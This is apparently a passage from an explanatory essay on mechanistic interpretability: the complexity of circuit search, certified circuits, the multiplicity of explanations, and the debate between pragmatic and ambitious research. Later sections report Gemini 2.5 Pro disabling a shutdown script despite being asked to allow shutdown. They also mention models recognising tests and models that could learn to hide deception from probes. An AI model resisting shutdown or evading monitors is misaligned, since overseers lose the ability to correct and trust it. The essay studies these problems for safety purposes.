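One of the hard requests becomes manageable when the user limits it to a small set of units. An engineer can check whether a network can lose any combination of 20 chosen units with about a million runs per input ($2^{20}$), regardless of how many other units the network has.

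### Nine tests for 336 heads

The efficient method for sufficient circuits finds a quasi-minimal one, in which one unit is known to be indispensable and the rest may be superfluous. It begins by putting the units in some order, for example from the lowest importance score to the highest. Let $C_j$ be what remains after removing the first $j$ units. Removing none preserves the behaviour and removing all of them destroys it, so somewhere in the order there must be a $j$ with

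$$C_j(x) = M(x) \quad\text{and}\quad C_{j+1}(x) \neq M(x).$$

The method finds such a point by repeatedly halving the range. In a model with 336 heads, it first removes 168. If the behaviour survives, it tries removing 252, and if the behaviour is then lost, it tries 210. After nine tests, it might find that the behaviour survives the removal of the first 224 heads but not the first 225. The remaining 112 heads are then a sufficient circuit, with the 225th head as its breaking point.

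The guarantee covers only the inputs tested, and up to 111 of those 112 heads may be unnecessary. The behaviour might also fail and recover several times along the order, as it can in a network whose constants cancel out, and the search finds only one of the failure points. A different order could produce a much smaller circuit.

Conmy and colleagues (2023) wrote a program that finds circuits by going through a network and removing each component whose loss changes the output only slightly. Adolfi and colleagues argue that because the program is efficient, it is unlikely to solve the hard problems but well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. That would explain why such programs give useful results even though their circuits often contain unnecessary parts and vary with the settings.

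### Hard in the worst case

These theorems show that no efficient method works on every network, including networks built to encode a puzzle about acquaintances. They don't show that circuits are hard to find in trained networks, which may be more orderly. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because current methods often produce unfaithful or conflicting circuits. That evidence is ambiguous, since a poor method could produce such circuits even if the problem were easy.

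The proofs also require identical output, and Adolfi and colleagues leave open whether allowing a small difference would make the search easier. They analyse neurons in plain feed-forward networks. The MLPs in transformers are such networks, so the results apply to searches for neurons there, but the proofs don't directly cover searches over attention heads.

### Proofs over a range of inputs

Hadad and colleagues accept the heavy computation and work with small networks rather than look for a shortcut. They go through a network's components from the output back towards the input, removing a component only if verification software can certify that the circuit still agrees with the model throughout a region around each known input. For comparison, they run an ordinary version that checks agreement only on the known inputs, then test whether its circuits agree with the model throughout the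 same regions.

The table gives averages over about 100 searches per network, each based on three images. The networks classify handwritten digits, traffic signs and photographs of objects, or guide a taxiing aircraft from pictures of a runway.

| Network | Components | Ordinary search: size, time | Ordinary circuits that held throughout | Certified search: size, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runway (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8, 0.01 seconds | 9.5% | 6.8, 3 minutes |
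| Digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6, 0.3 seconds | 19.2% | 15.8, 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9, 0.1 seconds | 27.6% | 29.6, 17 minutes |
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5, 0.2 seconds | 46.5% | 19.2, 50 minutes |

The guarantee necessarily held for all the certified circuits, because the search never removed a component without a certificate. Their size is more informative, since they were only slightly larger than the ordinary circuits.

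For the three classifiers, Hadad and colleagues' certificate covers only the score for the correct class. A certified circuit could match the model's score for "stop sign" but score another sign higher, and so give a different answer. The researchers also left out the 1 to 5 per cent of cases in which the software couldn't decide whether an ordinary circuit held.

Scale is a much bigger obstacle. The digit network has 10,479 weights, and Llama-3-8B has about 760,000 times as many. Verifying this kind of network exactly is NP-hard, so Hadad and colleagues limited the main part of each query to 45 seconds. They expect their method to work on larger models as verification software improves, but their results don't suggest that it will soon handle a language model.

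A circuit's faithfulness depends on what replaces the removed components. The second guarantee addresses this by covering every set of values those components can take across a region of inputs. Only 33 to 63 per cent of the circuits found by replacing removed components with zeros or averages passed this stricter test. Certified circuits were about the same size, but finding them took up to 90 minutes.

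### The price of a smaller circuit

A circuit that agrees with the model may still contain unnecessary parts. Hadad and colleagues describe four grades of minimality, which take very different amounts of work to reach.

| Grade | How to reach it | Tests for $n$ components | Tests for 72 components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Search by halving | About $\log_2 n$ | 7 |
| Locally minimal | Repeated passes, until no single component can go | Up to $n(n+1)/2$ | Up to 2,628 |
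| Subset-minimal | One pass, if adding components never does harm | $n$ | 72 |
| Cardinally minimal | Search through groups of components | Can grow exponentially | Depends on the network |

A subset-minimal circuit meets a stricter condition than a locally minimal one, yet finding one takes fewer tests because the method also assumes monotonicity, which means that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Under this assumption, a single pass leaves no unnecessary components. Suppose it did leave one, $v$, so that some smaller circuit inside the final one was faithful without $v$. Every part of that smaller circuit was still present when the method tested $v$. By monotonicity, the other components present could not have made the circuit unfaithful, so the method would have removed $v$.

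Ordinary tests don't guarantee monotonicity. In the earlier network that adds $A$, −1 and +1, the circuit $\{A\}$ is faithful but $\{A, +1\}$ is not. Hadad and colleagues prove that monotonicity holds if a circuit must agree with the model on every input in the region and for every combination of values the removed components could take. This is because returning a component to the circuit gives it its correct value, which was already one of the values allowed. The condition is demanding because two neurons that read the same pixels can't normally take every combination of values.

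To find the smallest circuit of all, they look for blocking sets, which are groups of components whose removal breaks the behaviour. If monotonicity holds, the smallest faithful circuit is the smallest set that shares a component with every blocking set, and the smallest blocking set is the smallest set that shares a component with every faithful circuit. In the two-unit network from earlier, the faithful circuits are $\{a\}$, $\{b\}$ and $\{a,b\}$, and the only blocking set is $\{a,b\}$.

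Listing every blocking set quickly becomes impractical, so Hadad and colleagues considered only groups of up to three neurons in their experiments on the digit network. This gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the circuit from a single pass was exactly that size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit existed.

### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

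Even the smallest circuit may not be the only one of its size, as $\{a\}$ and $\{b\}$ show. Counting all the sufficient circuits in a network is intractable in general, so listing them all is realistic only for tiny networks. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) made such lists in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* to find out whether the usual tests of a mechanistic explanation leave only one candidate.

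Their main example is a network trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. The network has two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. There are several ways to compute XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they aren't both 1. Another is to check for "first but not second" or "second but not first".

They first ran every possible circuit on its own and found 85 that reproduced XOR perfectly. They then interpreted each circuit by assigning every neuron a logical operation consistent with its activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total.

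The number of possible interpretations can multiply with each neuron that has more than one reading. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, so its activation is 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if a researcher counts any activation above 0.5 as "on", and AND if she sets the threshold at 1.5. Both readings fit the neuron's behaviour, and six neurons with two readings each would allow up to 64 combinations.

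Researchers can also start from an algorithm and look for it inside the network. To test a possible match, they patch activations from one run into another, make the corresponding change to the algorithm's intermediate values, and check that the network and the algorithm give the same output. Méloux and colleagues tried only two algorithms for XOR and found 159 ways to map them onto the network that passed every test. These included mappings for each algorithm, so the tests couldn't determine which one the network used.

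Larger networks had far more explanations. As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the searches found nothing. Fewer than 2 per cent of the networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. However, networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four functions. A large model that must use its capacity for many tasks might therefore have fewer alternative explanations.

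These totals overstate how much the explanations disagree. A circuit here is a set of neurons and connections, so adding a useless connection to a perfect circuit can produce another perfect circuit with the same mechanism. Even the two-unit network has three sufficient circuits, although only two are minimal. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so there are few chances to prove an interpretation wrong. The two competing algorithms are a more serious problem, because they differ on what the network computes on the way to its answer. According to Méloux and colleagues, choosing the simplest explanation would not have singled one out.

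Méloux and colleagues looked for the same problem in a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could list circuits only for its last few layers, where they found 3,209. Each of these forms a circuit for the whole network when combined with the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many. But the last layers have only one more input than the XOR network, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of scale. The researchers acknowledge that toy networks differ drastically from language models and that the problem may not arise in the same way in language models. They add that anyone who expects it to disappear should explain why.

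### When several explanations are harmless

Some researchers accept having several explanations of a model's behaviour, as long as each one predicts the behaviour and can be used to control it. Physicists can likewise describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics and get identical predictions. In interpretability, Makelov and colleagues (2023) warned that an intervention can work by activating a normally dormant pathway, so that it misrepresents how the model works. Wu and colleagues (2024) replied, among other things, that an explanation obtained in this way can still be used to predict and manipulate the model's behaviour.

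Joshi and colleagues object to a related view, that researchers should judge their methods by success on well-chosen test tasks. Such a task stands in for a real goal, and success on it is informative only if it rules out explanations that would pass the test but fail at the goal. The English test of the autoencoder entry for "living room" could not rule out that the entry responded only to the English phrase.

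The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Joshi and colleagues don't insist on a single explanation for every purpose. They want researchers to state which explanations fit the evidence equally well and whether the differences matter for the task. A probe can detect a concept even if the method has linearly mixed the concept's directions with others, because training the probe can undo the mixture. Steering requires the method to separate the group of directions that carries the concept from the rest. Editing a single piece of knowledge requires identifying the individual directions. They propose these as minimum requirements and leave the question of what is enough in practice to experiments.

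Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence allowed, for instance when a paper refers to "the circuit" after showing only that a circuit has an effect. They interpreted common verbs such as "encodes" in a strong sense, so some of these mismatches may come from loose wording rather than faulty research.

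A researcher with two explanations can sometimes make use of their disagreement by finding an input on which they differ and running the model on it. In the two-unit network, comparing $\{a\}$ with $\{b\}$ leads to −1, the input that exposes the fault in $b$. A tester looking for vulnerabilities may therefore learn more from two conflicting circuits than from one.

### Which guarantees each goal needs

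An engineer who prunes a model needs only one working subset, so having 84 others isn't a problem and even makes her more likely to find one. She doesn't need the smallest subset, only one that fits her hardware, and she can use the efficient halving method with a good importance score. However, subsets with the same score on her test may differ on rare requests, as the previous section described. If she has several candidates of the right size, she should compare them on requests she didn't use to find them.

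A developer who wants to stop a behaviour has to block every path that can produce it. If she finds one of 85 circuits and disables it, the others may still work. Finding the smallest set that blocks them all is one of the hardest problems in the table. Checking a set she already has can be much easier. With monotonicity, she only needs to remove the set from the full network and see whether the behaviour stops, because if some circuit could work without the set, the full network could too. Without monotonicity, this check can give the wrong answer, as it would in the network with constants. In either case, the check covers only the inputs she tries.

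Assurance requires claims that hold beyond the tested inputs. It doesn't require a unique explanation, because one valid proof is enough. Suppose verification shows that a circuit's score for a harmful output stays within $\delta$ of the model's throughout some region, and that the circuit's score never exceeds $t$ there. Then for every input $z$ in the region,

$$M(z) \le C(z) + \delta \le t + \delta.$$

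If $t + \delta$ is below the level at which the model produces the harmful output, the developer has her guarantee, even if many other circuits would have worked equally well. But to certify the first inequality, the software has to analyse the full model as well as the circuit. Software that can do that may also be able to check the model's score directly, in which case the developer wouldn't need the circuit.

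## Should research aim at these goals directly or at full understanding first?

If software can check a model's behaviour directly, researchers don't need to explain it with a circuit. Many other safety problems might also be solvable without explaining most of the network. Some researchers look for such solutions now, while others think only a full understanding of neural networks will remain useful as models change. Still others doubt that either kind of work deserves much of the effort available for AI safety.

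### Measurable tasks and simple methods

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, explains why the company's interpretability team stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The researchers were disappointed with their progress, and most existing methods worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. Meanwhile, models had begun to do things worth investigating, such as recognising when they are being tested.

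The team wants artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people), to turn out well. Nobody can experiment on AGI yet, so a project starts with a nearer goal, such as stopping models from behaving differently in tests. The researchers then choose a proxy task, which is a task on a current model that stands in for this goal and gives a measurable result. Their main example is Anthropic's attempt to suppress test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The problem suited interpretability researchers because it is very hard to write tests realistic enough to fool a capable model, and steering the model's internal activations doesn't require such tests.

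A stand-in task is worth choosing only if success would convince researchers that they were closer to the real goal. Nanda's team learned this from its work on sparse autoencoders. In early 2024, it tried to make them reconstruct activations more accurately without using more entries. The scores improved, but nobody could say how small the error had to be for the autoencoders to be useful. The team learned more by using autoencoders to detect harmful requests, where plain linear probes did better. In his talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda says autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected explanations, but probes and steering vectors work better when researchers already know which concept they are looking for.

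The team also tries the simplest method first, as it did when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes resisted a shutdown. The model was solving maths problems in a terminal and had been told that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown before it finished. It could disable the shutdown script and sometimes did, even after an explicit request to allow the shutdown. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers changed the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied, so they didn't need to look at its activations.

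Researchers on the team may also explore without a task in mind. Nanda's example is reading transcripts from Gemini 3's training. But they set a time limit, ideally two weeks, and then look for a task that could test whether they have found something true and useful.

These rules make it harder for researchers to fool themselves, because a measurable result can prove them wrong. But even the team's main example is difficult to interpret. Its post says that Anthropic's tests had been measuring test recognition instead of alignment, and that interpretability researchers fixed the problem. Anthropic's results were more mixed. No steering direction made the finished model misbehave as often as its predecessor, so part of the improvement was probably genuine. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to verify whether a behaviour depends on test recognition or is a side effect of the steering.

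Another objection is that nobody can foresee the uses of a major discovery. Newton could not have planned his mechanics around its applications, and a two-week limit might end the most important work too early. The team concedes this might be true, and its members disagree about how much of the field should be driven by curiosity. They still want more researchers to move towards practical problems, because they think curiosity-driven work already attracts more people than its value justifies.

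### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) defends the older aim of full understanding. Gao, an OpenAI researcher giving his personal opinion, compares current methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each experiment provides a little information, and the combined results can be misleading. A debugger, which lets the programmer inspect the running program, can expose several wrong assumptions at once. Similarly, understanding a network's mechanism could show whether it is scheming when its behaviour is consistent with either possibility.

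He also expects AGI to look very different from current models. A developer who understands why a safety method works is more likely to know which changes would make it fail than one who adjusted settings until it worked.

Gao thinks researchers can measure progress towards full understanding. In one test, they write an explanation of when each feature is active, predict the activations from the explanations, and run the model on the predicted values. If the explanations are right, the model should perform about as well as before. Other tests check whether a circuit is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. Every current method scores zero on the strictest tests, so Gao proposes starting with weaker ones and gradually making them harder.

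As evidence of progress, Gao points to the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to choose names. It has 26 attention heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total, and doesn't cover the MLPs. His team can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison favours the new method, because the team trained its models from scratch to be easier to interpret. Gao guesses that the technique could also explain existing models. He hopes to produce an interpretable equivalent of GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 model, and to learn from it how to build a larger one.

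A commenter on Gao's post argues that full understanding is unattainable because models learn more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. Asking only one question at a time doesn't avoid the problem, because answering it with certainty would require showing that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates the answer. Self-repair makes less certain answers unreliable too. The commenter still likes most of the projects Gao describes and thinks many are more likely than pragmatic work to apply to very different systems.

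AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* similarly expresses doubt that anyone can explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for people to grasp. A terabyte could hold about two million books of 500,000 characters each. Much of a model may be redundant, as pruning suggests, but an explanation a thousand times shorter than the model would still fill 2,000 books. Researchers could read only the parts relevant to their question, but they would then be relying on partial understanding, as the pragmatists do.

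Even a careful explanation of a small network may turn out to be incomplete. Barez and colleagues give the example of networks trained on group operations, which generalize operations such as addition. In 2023, Chughtai and colleagues proposed an explanation of the algorithm these networks learn. In 2024, Stander and colleagues argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed another. In 2025, Wu and colleagues showed that both were incomplete.

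### Anthropic's target for 2027

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that the company aims by 2027 to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems", a target well short of full understanding. He compares the long-term aim to an MRI scan, which a developer would use to diagnose a model and, after treating it through training, to check the result. He would "bet strongly" that such a scan will work even on very advanced AI within five to ten years.

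He is worried because he thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, while five to ten years from his essay is 2030 to 2035. He supports limits on chip exports to China partly because they might give democracies a one- or two-year lead, some of which they could use for interpretability. Even two years would be too short, because the gap between his dates is at least three years.

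Anthropic had identified over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model, but Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more. On that estimate, researchers had found at most about 3 per cent.

In its 2026 safety reports, Anthropic still treats internal analysis as just one of several sources of evidence, and in AuditBench, tools that used a model's internals did not help the auditing agent with the best-hidden behaviours. Anthropic therefore looks unlikely to meet its target on time, although "most model problems" is vague enough that people could disagree about whether it had.

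### How the sceptics' case has aged

In their 2022 survey, Räuker and colleagues judged that interpretability research had been largely unproductive for engineers. A year later, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie went further in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, which examined the proposed ways interpretability could reduce AI risk and found most of them unconvincing. Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, replied that the uses of basic science are hard to foresee. That is a good reason not to demand a complete plan from every project, but it applies to all basic science, so it isn't a reason for someone with a limited budget to fund interpretability over something else.

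Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, answers the complaint about engineering with examples. Zeiler and Fergus used their method for studying image classifiers to find a classifier that was among the best of its time. The discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, an alternative to transformers, and a discovery about the internals of vision transformers led to better vision transformers. These examples undermine the view that the field has been unproductive, but they concern performance, so they don't answer Ségerie.

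The probes Google has deployed with Gemini answer him better, because they monitor for dangerous requests at a tiny fraction of the cost of a second language model. Other results give his doubts more support. Tools that don't use a model's internals were best at finding planted objectives, and ordinary retraining repaired emergent misalignment about as well as steering did.

The more detailed methods are also still expensive. Researchers trace circuits with cross-layer transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and can take thousands of GPU hours to train for a model with 9 billion weights. Barez and colleagues want anyone planning a large investment in interpretability to estimate how much the same money would improve safety if spent elsewhere.

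### Testing whether understanding helps

Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model makes it safer "largely untested", but they leave open whether it is true. They recommend combining interpretability with behavioural tests, safety training and other safeguards. They consider better evaluation and safety benchmarks the field's most urgent need, and propose judging each method in five ways.

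| Dimension | Question | Example of a measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do the importance scores match the effects of interventions? | Correlation between the scores and the effects of ablation |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour does the explanation cover? | Share of inputs on which the identified components have a meaningful effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive changes that shouldn't matter? | Agreement between runs with different random seeds |
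| Causal validity | Are the components necessary, sufficient and specific to the behaviour? | Performance lost through ablation, compared with random components |
| Human interpretability | Can people use the explanation? | Improvement in how well people predict or repair the model |

Under Barez and colleagues' protocol, researchers first define the model, the behaviour and what counts as success, then choose baselines. They run the method with several random seeds and settings, measure all five dimensions, and report failures as well as successes. Barez and colleagues warn that this could be too expensive for large studies, especially those with human participants.

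Only the human tests directly measure whether an explanation helps anyone. One of them compares how often people manage to repair a model's mistakes with and without it:

$$U = \Pr(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{explanation}) - \Pr(\text{error fixed} \mid \text{no explanation}).$$

If engineers fix 60 of 100 errors with the explanation and 45 without it, $U$ is 0.15. If other engineers spend the same time reading more of the model's answers and fix 62, the explanation helps, but no more than ordinary testing does.

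In their protocol, Barez and colleagues suggest random directions, the directions in which activations vary most, single neurons and probes as baselines. These all use the model's internals, so they would not show whether people could have achieved the same result without interpretability. The protocol would test this if it also included prompting and reading the model's written reasoning, in line with Google DeepMind's rule of trying simple methods first.

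### What the disagreement comes down to

The two camps disagree less than the titles of their posts suggest. Google DeepMind calls full reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and can't rule out that it would work with more time. Gao admits that full understanding may be impossible. Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead, according to Wiblin, who interviewed him for a podcast, but he still gave Gao comments on a draft. Some work also fits both approaches. For example, training a model to be easier to interpret is a practical engineering project that could also lead to a much fuller understanding.

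Researchers disagree about how soon AI will become dangerous and how much it will have changed by then. Google DeepMind's team takes the chance of AGI within two to five years seriously enough to particularly value work that produces results in that time. It also expects the first dangerous systems to resemble current language models. Gao expects them to look very different, in which case findings about today's models may be of little use. The evidence so far is mixed. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of many small MLPs, patching one activation can change which MLPs later layers use, which makes the result harder to interpret. But Barez and colleagues report that researchers have adapted steering vectors to models without standard attention, with varying success, so shortcuts can sometimes carry over to new designs.

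The camps also disagree about how well stand-in tasks track the real goal. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that recognises only explicit thoughts such as "I should lie now", which could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss every strategic deception. Joshi and colleagues argue that a task is informative only if explanations that would fail at the goal also fail the task. Yogesh goes further in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, saying that researchers must commit either to understanding the machine or to improving a measurement. That is too strict, because a prediction can test understanding. For instance, if one direction controls refusal, removing it should make a model comply with harmful requests. Gao's own measures are also stand-ins, since a high score for a circuit in a small model is valuable only if it leads to understanding larger models.

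A good stand-in can also stop working once developers rely on it. If they train a model until a probe no longer detects deception, the model may have learned to hide the signal instead of becoming honest. One of Gao's supporters argues that a deeper understanding would be harder to evade and let developers correct the cause. Barez and colleagues likewise rate the ambitious approach as more robust to deception, but they are judging methods that don't yet work on the largest models.

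Partial understanding is useful evidence to combine with other tests, which supports the pragmatists. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a mechanism for deception, which is equally likely to be anywhere in the network. Researchers examine part of the network, always recognise the mechanism if it is there, and find nothing. The miss rate in the earlier formula for a clean audit is then the share of the network they left unexamined. Examining 30 per cent of the network lowers the chance that the model contains the mechanism to about 7 per cent, and examining 90 per cent lowers it to about 1 per cent. But a developer relying on this evidence alone to lower the chance to 0.1 per cent would have to examine just over 99 per cent of the network, which would require something close to the full understanding that Gao wants.
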